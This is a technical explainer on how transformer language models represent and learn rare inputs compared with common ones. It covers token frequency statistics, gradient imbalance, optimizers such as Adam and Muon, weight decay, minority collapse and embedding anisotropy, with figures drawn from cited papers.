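# How neural networks represent and process rare inputs compared with common ones

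## What makes an input rare for a neural network?

An input is rare for a neural network when the network's training data contain few examples similar to it. The similarity may be in a word, a fact, an idea or an arrangement of familiar words, and the number of examples depends on which data one examines. A language model, for instance, is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time, and developers train it on hundreds of billions or trillions of these pieces. A few hundred words make up more than half of ordinary English text, while most words, names and facts seldom appear.

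### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Before a transformer processes a sentence such as "The sculptor left their house in Teotihuacan," a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models has 128,256 entries. Common words usually have their own entry, whereas a word like "hippopotamus" may be split into several tokens. For simplicity, each word in the example will count as one token.

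The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the token's embedding, one row of a large table whose values the model learns in training. The row for "their" is the same wherever the word occurs. From there on, each position in the sentence has its own vector, the hidden state, which starts out as the embedding and changes from layer to layer. A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state *h*:

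h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

(These formulas omit a rescaling step before each block.) Attention brings in information from the current position and earlier ones, so the hidden state at "their" can include information from "sculptor". The feed-forward block processes each position separately. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the running sum is the only channel between the blocks, so it must contain any information about "Teotihuacan" that a later layer can use.

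The feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the hidden state, and that number is large when the state matches the pattern in the neuron's incoming weights. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this number and adds the result to the block's output.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a second table, the unembedding, to get one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one: p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the same path from lookup to probabilities. At the position of "in", these are the probabilities of each possible next token, and the right answer is "Teotihuacan".

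Training usually measures how wrong that prediction was with cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss, measured in nats, is 1.6 if that probability was 0.2 and 10.8 if it was 1 in 50,000. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Kim (2025) trained small models on educational web pages and measured the loss for each word, adding up the losses of its tokens if it had several. With a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, the loss averaged 4.1 nats over the 2,500 most common words and 11.2 over the 20,000 rarest. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the text, so a common token influences those adjustments far more often than a rare one.

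### Zipf's law

Word counts follow a surprisingly regular pattern. Rank the words of a large text from most to least common, and the frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. This is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who popularized it in the 1930s; the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup had published the pattern in 1916. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, write it as

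f(r) = C / r^α

where r is the rank, C a constant that depends on the size of the text, and α an exponent close to 1. With α = 1, the word at rank 100 occurs a hundredth as often as the word at rank 1. In the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times and "of", in second place, 36,411 times.

The formula implies that a small share of the vocabulary makes up most of a text. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words and α = 1, the ten most common words should make up about 24% of a text, the top 500 about 56% and the top 2,500 about 69%. Actual counts are close to these figures. *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026) reports that the top ten account for over 20% of the words in enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia. In the educational web text that Kim used, the top 500 words make up about 58% of the text and the top 2,500 about 75%.

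Zipf's law is only an approximation, though. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 books, and the best version passed a standard statistical test on just over 40% of them. This matters little here, because plain counts show that word use is concentrated in a few common words, whatever curve fits them best.

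Whether an input is rare also depends partly on the tokenizer. Kim found that a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens gives over 95% of the 2,500 most common words their own token. Entries added beyond that are mostly less common strings, so a larger vocabulary contains more rare tokens. A rare word may also contain no rare tokens, since the tokenizer may build it from common pieces.

### Four kinds of rarity

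**Rare tokens** are the easiest case because they can be counted. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) ran the Llama 3 tokenizer over WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles totalling about 120 million tokens. Only 65,569 of the 128,256 vocabulary entries occurred at all. After leaving out a few symbols, they sorted these by count into ten groups of equal size. Tokens in the bottom group occurred once or twice each, and those in the top group at least 1,856 times. They call tokens in the bottom three groups rare, such as "toujours", which puts the cut-off at about 20 occurrences.

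**Rare facts** can consist entirely of common words. "Miller" and "Paris" are both common, but the fact that a particular Miller was born in Paris may appear on a single web page. The relevant number is then the co-occurrence count, which is how many documents or passages mention both. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares these counts with a measure of how simply a model represents a relation, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. The measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the co-occurrence count, 0.66 with the count of the subject alone and 0.59 with the count of the object alone. These results suggest that single-word counts leave out relevant information, but they do not isolate a cause, because a pair can only be frequent if both of its members are, so the three counts overlap.

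**Rare concepts** are harder to identify because no fixed string stands for them. A rare disease has a name, but a patient may describe it as tiredness, fever and sore joints. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a model represents internally. Under the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions, so rare features may have to share dimensions with others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, cites a study in which open models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases in a set of patient records, even when the prompt included the relevant signs. Rare diseases are hard for doctors to diagnose too, so that figure reflects the difficulty of the diagnoses as well as their rarity.

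**Rare combinations** put familiar parts together in an unfamiliar way. "Can you send me the Rechnung by Friday?" combines ordinary English with one ordinary German word (for "invoice"). Badhe and colleagues report that models often slip back into the dominant language when people mix two. They attribute this to the combination, because the models can handle each language separately. Anyone who knows both languages can work out the meaning of the invoice sentence from its parts, whereas a fact such as a person's birthplace can't be deduced from their name.

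Almost every input is rare if we count exact combinations of tokens. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) took text that was not in the training set of the Pile, a large open corpus, and checked how much of the wording before each token also occurred in that training set, which held 360 billion tokens. At the median position the longest match was six tokens, so including one more preceding token gave a string that the training set did not contain. Language models would be useless if they failed on every string missing from their training data, so the rarity that matters is probably that of the *type* of arrangement, which is much harder to count.

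### Rare in which dataset?

"Toujours", an everyday French word meaning "always", is rare in WikiText-103 because English Wikipedia contains little French. Many of the vocabulary entries that never occur in WikiText-103 presumably belong to other languages or to program code, and would be common in a different corpus.

A cut-off for rarity also means little without the size of the corpus. A token that occurs once in the 120 million tokens of WikiText-103 has a rate of about 8 per billion. Jaiswal and colleagues calculate that a token at that rate would occur about 1,660 times in a training run of 200 billion tokens. In one of Kim's analyses, the "rare" words come from the bottom of a list in which every word occurs at least 10,000 times. That list covers about a trillion words, so its minimum rate is about 10 per billion, close to the rate of a token that occurs once in WikiText-103.

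A further complication is that developers train a modern chatbot in stages, on different data. The first stage, pretraining, uses a huge general corpus. Then come instruction data, which are curated examples of good answers, and preference data, in which someone has marked the better of two answers. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted the same phrases in two pretraining corpora (the Pile and Dolma) and in the later data for OLMo 2, an open model. The rates are per billion tokens:

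| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Instruction data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase is almost absent from pretraining data but frequent in the later datasets. "I don't have time" becomes rarer after pretraining, and its count falls even more than its rate because the later datasets are so much smaller. The version of Dolma that Šekrst searched has about 2.6 trillion tokens, and the preference data has about half a billion. At the phrase's rate in each, that works out to roughly 950,000 occurrences in Dolma and fewer than 90 in the preference data.

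By the same arithmetic, if a less common phrase had a rate of one per billion in both datasets, it would occur about 2,600 times in Dolma and would probably be missing from the preference data. Šekrst found that phrases reporting a chatbot's speech, such as "the chatbot said", occur 1,415 times in Dolma and once in the instruction and preference data combined, which is about what one would expect from the difference in size. So a model can see many examples of a topic in pretraining while the data that teach it which answers people prefer contain none.

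### How researchers count

Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues built infini-gram, a tool that counts phrases using a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the places where "I don't have time" begins are next to one another. The software finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the search range, and their positions in the list give the count. The index takes 7 bytes per token, and a count on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Infini-gram covers both the Pile and Dolma.

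Counting how often a fact appears requires a different search, because the two names in it may be far apart. For the open OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues rebuilt the batches of text used in training and counted how often two names fell into the same sequence. The search covered about 10,000 names and 2 trillion tokens, and took about a day on 900 processors. Counts over whole documents were slightly higher, because training splits long documents into pieces, which can separate two names. Both counts are approximate, since a passage can mention Miller and Paris without saying that Miller was born there, but earlier work found the approximation to be quite accurate.

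For closed models, any estimate of how rare an input was in training is partly guesswork, because the developers do not publish the training data. Researchers can count occurrences in an open corpus and assume that the closed one resembles it. This is most reliable for common words and less reliable for rarer ones. Even among the 2,500 most common words, Kim found an overlap of only about 75% between two English web corpora. Merullo and colleagues instead use a statistical model that takes measurements of a language model's internals and estimates how often a name occurred in its training data. It also worked on a language model trained on a different corpus, but it gives approximate ranges and requires access to the weights, which the developers of many leading models also withhold.

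### Reward models, safety classifiers and silent failures

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a network to predict the choice. Usually, the difference between the two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer. The developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well, so the chatbot can learn the reward model's errors. Badhe and colleagues describe the datasets for reward models as small and heavily skewed towards common cases.

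A safety classifier labels text as harmful or harmless. Some safety classifiers are language models that check a user's request or a chatbot's reply. Others are probes, small classifiers that take another model's hidden states as input. The classifier typically produces a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which the system blocks the text or alerts someone. How well it recognizes a type of harm depends partly on its labeled training examples, and a type that is well covered in pretraining may have no labeled examples.

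A silent failure is a wrong output that looks as confident as a right one and that nothing in the system flags. Examples include a chatbot inventing a birthplace in fluent prose, a reward model giving a bad answer a high score, and a safety classifier confidently labeling a dangerous text as harmless. Badhe and colleagues report that models often respond to questions on rare topics with fluent falsehoods instead of expressing doubt. High loss on a rare token is not enough to show a silent failure, because the model may have spread its probability thinly over many candidates, which a monitor could detect, instead of putting nearly all of it on a single wrong one.

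## Why does training treat rare inputs differently?

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and few of those steps teach the model when a rare token is the right answer. At nearly every position in the text, a rare token is one of the many wrong answers that the model should make less likely. Some training methods widen the resulting gap between rare and common tokens, and others narrow it. The average loss, which developers usually watch, can hide this gap.

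### The gradient for one token

A model's score for token k is z(k) = w(k) · h, where h is the final hidden state and w(k) is the token's output vector, its row of the unembedding. If the next token is y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(j))

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes with each weight. If we differentiate L with respect to z(k), the first term gives −1 when k is the right answer and 0 otherwise. The second term gives the softmax probability p(k). Since z(k) changes with w(k) at the rate h, the gradient for the output vector is

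(p(k) − 1[k = y]) h

where 1[k = y] is 1 if k is the right answer and 0 if not. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, with a step size η:

w(k) ← w(k) + η (1[k = y] − p(k)) h

When "Teotihuacan" comes next, training moves its output vector towards the hidden state in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. At every other position, training moves the vector away from the hidden state in proportion to p. If a token occurs once in 120 million tokens, its vector moves away about 120 million times for each time it moves closer.

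Each push is tiny, so we also need to compare the totals. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work out the average step at the start of training, when the model gives all V tokens the same probability. It is proportional to

f(k) h̄(k) − h̄ / V

Here f(k) is the token's frequency, h̄(k) is the average hidden state where k is the right answer, and h̄ is the average over all positions. The Llama 3 vocabulary has V = 128,256 entries, so 1/V is about 7.8 per million. If h̄(k) and h̄ have similar lengths, the pushes on a token that occurs once in WikiText-103 (8.3 per billion) add up to roughly 940 times the pulls, and the totals would balance for a token that occurs about 940 times. At least eight of the ten frequency groups that Jaiswal and colleagues used lie below that count.

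This imbalance shrinks as the model learns to give rare tokens low probabilities. Once the average p(k) equals f(k), the pulls and pushes have about the same total weight, but the pulls come from a few contexts and the pushes come from all the others. According to *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), training pushes rare tokens away from most hidden states, and the tokens end up bunched together regardless of their meaning.

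### How many updates a rare token gets

A token's input embedding gets no such pushes, because the model looks it up only where the token occurs. A batch (the text the model processes before each change to its weights) therefore gives the embedding a gradient only if it contains the token. The chance that a batch of n tokens contains a token with frequency f is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Jaiswal and colleagues apply this to 200 billion training tokens in batches of 8 × 2,048 = 16,384, which makes about 12.2 million steps. A token that occurs once in WikiText-103 then gets an update at nearly all of its 1,660 or so occurrences. For a very common token, with a frequency of 0.0083, they give 1.66 billion updates, a million times as many. That figure is impossible, because an embedding gets at most one update per step. It comes from using f × n as a shortcut for the chance above, which only works when f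 × n is small. Here it is 136, the average number of times the token occurs in one batch, so 1.66 billion is the number of occurrences. Working out both quantities from their numbers gives:

| Occurrences in WikiText-103 | Occurrences in 200 billion tokens | Steps that update the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| 10 | 16,600 | 16,600 |
| 1,856 | 3.1 million | 2.7 million |
| 1 million | 1.66 billion | 12.2 million |

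The gap in updates is therefore about 7,400-fold. The same shortcut affects their estimate of the total gradient signal. They conclude that the rare embedding gets at most 1/100,000 of the common one's signal, but their assumptions only support a limit of about 1/700.

The millionfold gap in occurrences still matters, because all 136 occurrences of the common token in a batch contribute to its gradient and can make it larger. The gap in updates also depends heavily on the batch size. With batches of 4 million tokens, training would take only 50,000 steps. The rare token would appear in about 1,630 of them and the common token in all of them, a gap of about 30-fold.

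These counts are mainly illustrative, because the frequencies come from Wikipedia, while the models were trained on a web corpus called DCLM. The formula also assumes that tokens are scattered at random, but a rare name tends to recur within one document, so it gets fewer separate updates than the formula predicts.

### What a model learns first

The average first step also suggests an order of learning. If we write h̄(k) as h̄ + d(k), where d(k) is whatever distinguishes the contexts in which k is the right answer, the step becomes

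(f(k) − 1/V) h̄ + f(k) d(k)

As long as the hidden states have something in common, the first term raises the scores of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones in nearly every context, so the model learns how often each token occurs. The second term teaches the model where a token belongs, and it is very small for rare tokens. A model should therefore learn that "Teotihuacan" is an unlikely word well before it learns which sentences the word is likely to appear in.

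Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyze a model that predicts each token only from the one before it. With squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the model's estimate of "j follows i" by 1 − ηf(i), where η is the learning rate and f(i) is the frequency of token i. The model therefore learns what follows a common token like "of" long before it learns what follows a rare one like "Teotihuacan". They calculate that with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the rarest token should follow itself about once in a billion tokens.

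A longer pattern can't be more frequent than the shorter patterns inside it, so by the same reasoning it should take even longer to learn. Real transformers are less constrained because they use the same weights for similar contexts, so they can learn something about "in Teotihuacan" from other place names.

Measurements agree with this order for single tokens. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained language models on film reviews and found that the more frequent a token was, the faster the models learned it. A similar pattern appeared for concepts in a toy task from *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), where a model had to identify organisms from attributes such as "needs oxygen". The model learned broad categories such as "animal" first, although its progress on broad and narrow categories was more even with a training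 method called Muon.

### Gradient descent and Adam

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent makes each change proportional to the gradient, so it learns rare tokens more slowly. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which each token has one weight and its loss is scaled by the token's frequency. After t steps, the remaining error for token k is (1 − ηf(k))ᵗ times the initial error, where η is the learning rate and f(k) is the token's frequency.

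A larger step size would speed up learning for rare tokens, but above about 1/f(1), where f(1) is the frequency of the most common token, that token's weight becomes unstable. Under Zipf's law, the token at rank k has a frequency of f(1)/k, so with a step size of 1/f(1), each step removes 1/k of the remaining error in that token's weight. For the token at rank 10,000, halving the error takes about 7,000 steps.

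Adam, for years the standard optimizer for language models, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. As a result, a weight with small gradients moves about as far per step as one with large gradients. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so f(k) cancels out completely.

Kunstner and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam by training the small version of GPT-2 on WikiText-103. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the text. With SGD, which estimates the gradient from one batch at a time, the model improved little or not at all on the groups with the rarest tokens, but with Adam it improved on every group.

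Language differs from images in many ways, so the researchers also created the imbalance artificially. They took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images for each of ten classes, and added about 10,000 classes with five images each. Gradient descent and Adam had both solved the original task. On the new one, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which held half the data, while Adam learned both the common and the rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD's results, which is further evidence that the imbalance itself causes difficulty.

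Kunstner and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified problem in which every example of a class is identical. Under gradient descent in continuous time, the loss of class k falls in proportion to 1 / (f(k) t), where f(k) is the class's frequency and t is training time, so a class that is ten times rarer needs ten times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on frequency. The setup favors sign descent because the inputs line up with the weights. Gradient descent can also fit every class quickly despite imbalance if the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they share almost nothing. Kunstner and colleagues studied mainly training loss and don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

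Kunstner and Bach have since calculated how the problem grows with vocabulary size, V. Under Zipf's law, the number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value is proportional to V^(1−ε) for gradient descent and √V for sign descent. For 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, these terms are about 31,600 and 316, a hundredfold difference before constant factors. The predictions fitted a two-token model of real web text. Sign descent loses its advantage when frequencies fall off much faster than under Zipf's law, because a few common tokens then account for most of the loss.

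Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found in *Is your batch size the problem?* that SGD with momentum (which averages recent gradients) can perform similarly to Adam on language models if the batches are small and the settings are well chosen. Token frequencies are the same at any batch size, so they cannot by themselves explain why the gap between SGD and Adam changes with batch size. Kunstner and colleagues had found a gap even when every step used the whole dataset, the largest possible batch. The two results are compatible if imbalance in token frequencies slows SGD mainly when batches are large, but it is still unclear why it would.

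### Muon and rare facts

Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, while Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once. Muon breaks the gradient matrix into a sum of independent directions, each with its own strength, then sets all the strengths to the same value. If common facts produce the strong directions and rare facts the weak ones, this should give rare facts a larger share of each update.

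Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, using synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. The researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters (weights) to answer questions such as where someone worked. All the optimizers soon reached near-perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. SGD did poorly on the rare ones, Adam did better, and Muon did clearly better than Adam.

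The usual version of Muon leaves the embeddings and output vectors to Adam, so the improvement doesn't come from them. In a separate test on web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 nats with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon on all the matrices inside the layers. Using Muon only for the feed-forward blocks and the attention matrices that carry content between positions gave 3.59, which is nearly the full improvement. Wang and colleagues argue that these are the parts of a transformer that store associations, such as the one between a person and an employer.

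They also prove that Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well in a one-layer model, whereas Adam's results depend on how the model represents the facts. The proof assumes that each fact has one of two frequencies and that different facts have orthogonal vectors, which requires as many dimensions as facts.

Muon's advantage also extends to common inputs. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* reports that small transformers trained on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, improved faster with Muon than with Adam or SGD on both frequent and rare tokens. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) varies the imbalance directly, training a 9-million-parameter model on artificial text. Greater imbalance widened the gap between the optimizers in a measure of how sharply the loss curves. Sharp curvature makes large steps risky, so this result suggests that Muon handles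 imbalance better, but curvature doesn't measure accuracy on rare tokens.

### Weight decay

Most training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep training stable. A common token's embedding gets frequent updates that can offset the shrinkage, but a rare token's embedding may go thousands of steps without an update.

Pinto and colleagues trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on 25,000 film reviews, or 75,000 in a larger version, with different amounts of decay. They compared the ordinary average loss, in which every occurrence counts equally, with a balanced loss, in which every vocabulary entry does. Here are the results on the training data, in nats:

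| Weight decay | Average loss | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

At a decay of 1.0, the balanced loss was about two and a half times as high as without decay, and the average loss was a third higher. Almost all of the harm was to rare tokens, defined here as those that occurred one to three times as the next token. Tokens that occurred about 20,000 to 59,000 times were largely unaffected. Someone who tracked only the average loss would see the smaller rise and could easily miss that it came from rare tokens.

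The effect is much weaker at a decay of 0.1, the value Jaiswal and colleagues used for their 2026 models, where the balanced loss rises by 6% and the average loss by 2%. Pinto and colleagues' models had also nearly memorized their training data. Accuracy averaged over vocabulary entries was above 98.7% at every level of decay, so the decay mostly made correct predictions less confident. With the smaller dataset and batches of 64 reviews, 10,000 steps are about 26 passes through the data, whereas large language models usually train on most of their pretraining text about once.

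Jaiswal and colleagues found that as pretraining continued, the embeddings of rare tokens shrank and those of common tokens grew. This would be expected if weight decay had a larger effect on rare tokens than their occasional updates did. But they used the same weight decay in every run, so they can't separate its effect from that of having few updates.

### Minority collapse

In theory, imbalance can even make rare classes impossible to tell apart. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified classifier in which the final hidden states are free variables instead of the output of earlier layers. Its classes come in two sizes, and as the ratio of the larger size to the smaller increases, the output vectors of the small classes draw closer together. Above a certain ratio these vectors become identical, and the classifier then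 gives all the small classes equal probabilities whatever the input. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

This happens because the output vectors and hidden states have a limited total length. The loss comes mostly from the large classes, so the best solution uses the available length to separate those classes from one another. Tighter limits, which correspond to stronger weight decay, lower the threshold.

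The result rests on several assumptions:

- There are exactly two class sizes.
- The hidden state has at least as many dimensions as there are classes.
- Training uses cross-entropy loss and continues until it reaches the best possible solution.

Even then, the proof covers only the limit as R goes to infinity. The evidence for a finite threshold comes from numerical solutions and from image classifiers with ten classes, in which the angles between the small classes' output vectors fell to zero. In another test, Fang and colleagues kept five or six images in each small class and added images to the large ones. At R = 1,000, the networks did worse on the small classes, even though those classes had lost no data.

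Language models train on data with imbalances far greater than 1,000 to 1, but most of these assumptions don't hold for them. Token frequencies vary continuously, pretraining stops well short of the best possible solution, and a model with 1 billion parameters may have 2,048 dimensions for 128,256 tokens.

Results from Jaiswal and colleagues allow a rough check of whether rare tokens all share one output vector. Their rarest group contains about 6,554 tokens. If all of these had the same vector, none could get a probability above 1/6,554, so the loss on each would be at least 8.8 nats. Their standard model's loss on this group was about 7.8 nats, calculated from the improvement they report for their own design (0.704 nats, or 9.0%). The tokens in this group therefore cannot all have the same vector in that model, although smaller sets of them still could.

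### Two attempts to help rare tokens

One remedy changes the training targets. Normally the right answer has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0. Syntactic smoothing, the method in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, moves a share α of that probability to the other tokens, mostly to those that occur as the same parts of speech as the right answer. In the gradient above, a target t(k) replaces 1[k = y], so the output vector of a rare noun k moves by η(t(k) − p(k))h. When another noun is the right answer, this vector may now move slightly toward h instead of away from it. This teaches the model that the word behaves like a noun, but nothing about its particular meaning.

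The study measures the bias towards common tokens using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. It compares a model's accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence has the more frequent tokens with its accuracy on pairs where the ungrammatical sentence has them. Standard models showed a gap of up to 13.7 percentage points. Syntactic smoothing reduced the gap in a small model trained on 10 million tokens, and performance on rare tokens improved.

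TIDE, the design that Jaiswal and colleagues propose, instead gives every token more vectors of its own. Alongside the usual embedding table, the model has K extra tables, and it looks up the current token in all of them. At each layer, a small component called a router uses the hidden state to choose weights α(1) to α(K+1), which add up to one. The layer then adds a weighted sum of the token's extra vectors M(1) to M(K) to the hidden state:

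h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′) + α(1) M(1) + … + α(K) M(K)

The remaining weight, α(K+1), goes to an empty slot that adds nothing, so the router can give the extra vectors less weight when the layer doesn't need them.

Jaiswal and colleagues trained a standard model and a TIDE model with eight extra tables, each on 200 billion tokens. TIDE reduced the loss in all ten frequency groups, and the reduction shrank steadily from 0.704 nats (9.0%) for the rarest tokens to 0.068 nats (2.4%) for the most common. In the last layer, the router gave the empty slot an average weight of 0.53 for the rarest tokens and 0.89 for the most common, so the extra vectors received more weight for rare tokens. Adding more tables helped further, but with diminishing returns. Two tables gave about 55% of the improvement on rare tokens that 24 tables did.

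TIDE attributes the gains to a K-fold increase in gradient signal, since every extra table gets an update whenever the token appears. But the token still appears only about 1,660 times, so the model has no more examples to learn from. The eight tables of 128,256 × 2,048 numbers also add about 2.1 billion parameters, twice as many as the original model has, although each token uses only a few rows of them. The comparison holds the amount of training text constant but not the number of stored parameters, so the extra storage could explain part of the gain.

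The average score on eight standard benchmarks rose from 61.4 to 63.0, but generating each token took about 14% longer. Jaiswal and colleagues tested the models only after pretraining, so it is unknown whether the benefit for rare tokens persists after instruction tuning or training on human preferences.

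## Where do rare tokens sit among a model's embeddings?

Where rare tokens sit depends on which table of vectors is meant. In the unembedding, which the model uses to predict tokens, training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in similar directions, so they tend to bunch together. In the embedding table, which represents input tokens, a rare token's vector may stay close to its random starting point, or weight decay may shrink it almost to zero. Many models use one table for both purposes (weight tying), and that table ends up more like an unembedding.

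### Measuring anisotropy

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so vectors spread evenly in all directions have an average cosine near 0. Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, and researchers usually measure it as the average cosine over random pairs.

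Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a shared offset of length 2 and an independent part of length 1. The independent parts are nearly at right angles to the offset and to each other, so the dot product of two vectors is about 2 × 2 = 4. Each vector is about √(2² + 1²) = √5 long, so the cosine between two vectors is about 4/5, or 0.8. The mean of all the vectors is roughly the offset, so subtracting it leaves only the independent parts, and the average cosine falls to about 0. A single shared offset can therefore produce high anisotropy, even if the vectors are otherwise unrelated.

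Current models vary a lot. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the average cosine in the input tables of six of them:

| Model | Tied? | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | yes | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | yes | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B | yes | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | no | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.01 |

In the example above, an average cosine of 0.45 corresponds to an offset about 0.9 times as long as the independent part, and 0.01 to an offset a tenth as long. Shravan lists GPT-OSS-120B as tied, but OpenAI released it with separate input and output tables. The three untied models have the lowest average cosines, but they also have the widest vectors and differ from the others in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tying. Shravan calls GPT-OSS-120B by far the most anisotropic of the six because its mean vector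 is the longest. But that length depends on the scale of the whole table, and the model's average cosine is only 0.05.

### Why do the vectors share a direction?

Gao and colleagues (2019) argued that rare and unused tokens cause the anisotropy. Training moves the output vectors of these tokens away from nearly every hidden state, and if the hidden states have something in common, the vectors all move in roughly the same direction. Biś and colleagues (2021) described the result as a drift of all the representations in one direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) report in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that Biś and colleagues removed nearly all of the anisotropy by subtracting the mean, as in the example above.

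These pushes can't move the average output vector by themselves, though. Under plain gradient descent, each step moves the correct token's vector towards the hidden state h by exactly as much as it moves all the other tokens' vectors away combined, because the probabilities add up to one. Rare tokens could still cluster without shifting the mean if many of them moved slightly one way and a few common tokens moved far the other way.

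*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes the drift to the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, the second moment. For a token's output vector, this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, so Adam enlarges the moves of rare tokens relative to those of common ones. Suppose that, without this scaling, one common token would move 9 units towards h and nine rare tokens would each move 1 unit away from it, so the moves would cancel out. If Adam made all ten moves 1 unit long, they would add up to 1 − 9 = −8, and the mean vector would move 0.8 units away from h.

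The proposed remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces the separate second moments with their average over the vocabulary, so the updates cancel out again. This might slow the learning of rare tokens, since separate rescaling partly explains why Adam learns them faster than gradient descent does.

To test whether anisotropy depends on rare tokens, Godey and colleagues measured hidden states in models such as ByT5, which work with characters or bytes and so have no long tail of rare word pieces. All of these models were substantially anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than the others. In the speech transformers they tested, the average cosine similarity between hidden states was at least 0.2 in every layer. Some bytes are rare too, so these tests don't fully remove frequency imbalance, but they make it unlikely that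 rare word pieces are the only cause of anisotropy.

They suggest that self-attention is responsible. A layer calculates how strongly one position attends to another using the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, both computed from hidden states. If the queries share a direction and the keys share a similar one, the dot products can become large, which lets attention concentrate on a few tokens. Adding a shared offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer block made its attention more concentrated. Across saved training checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and average key also lined up, in the same or opposite directions, as attention grew more concentrated.

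Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested had little anisotropy, which fits their explanation. But two image transformers, ViT and MiT, also had little, so self-attention doesn't make anisotropy inevitable, despite the paper's title.

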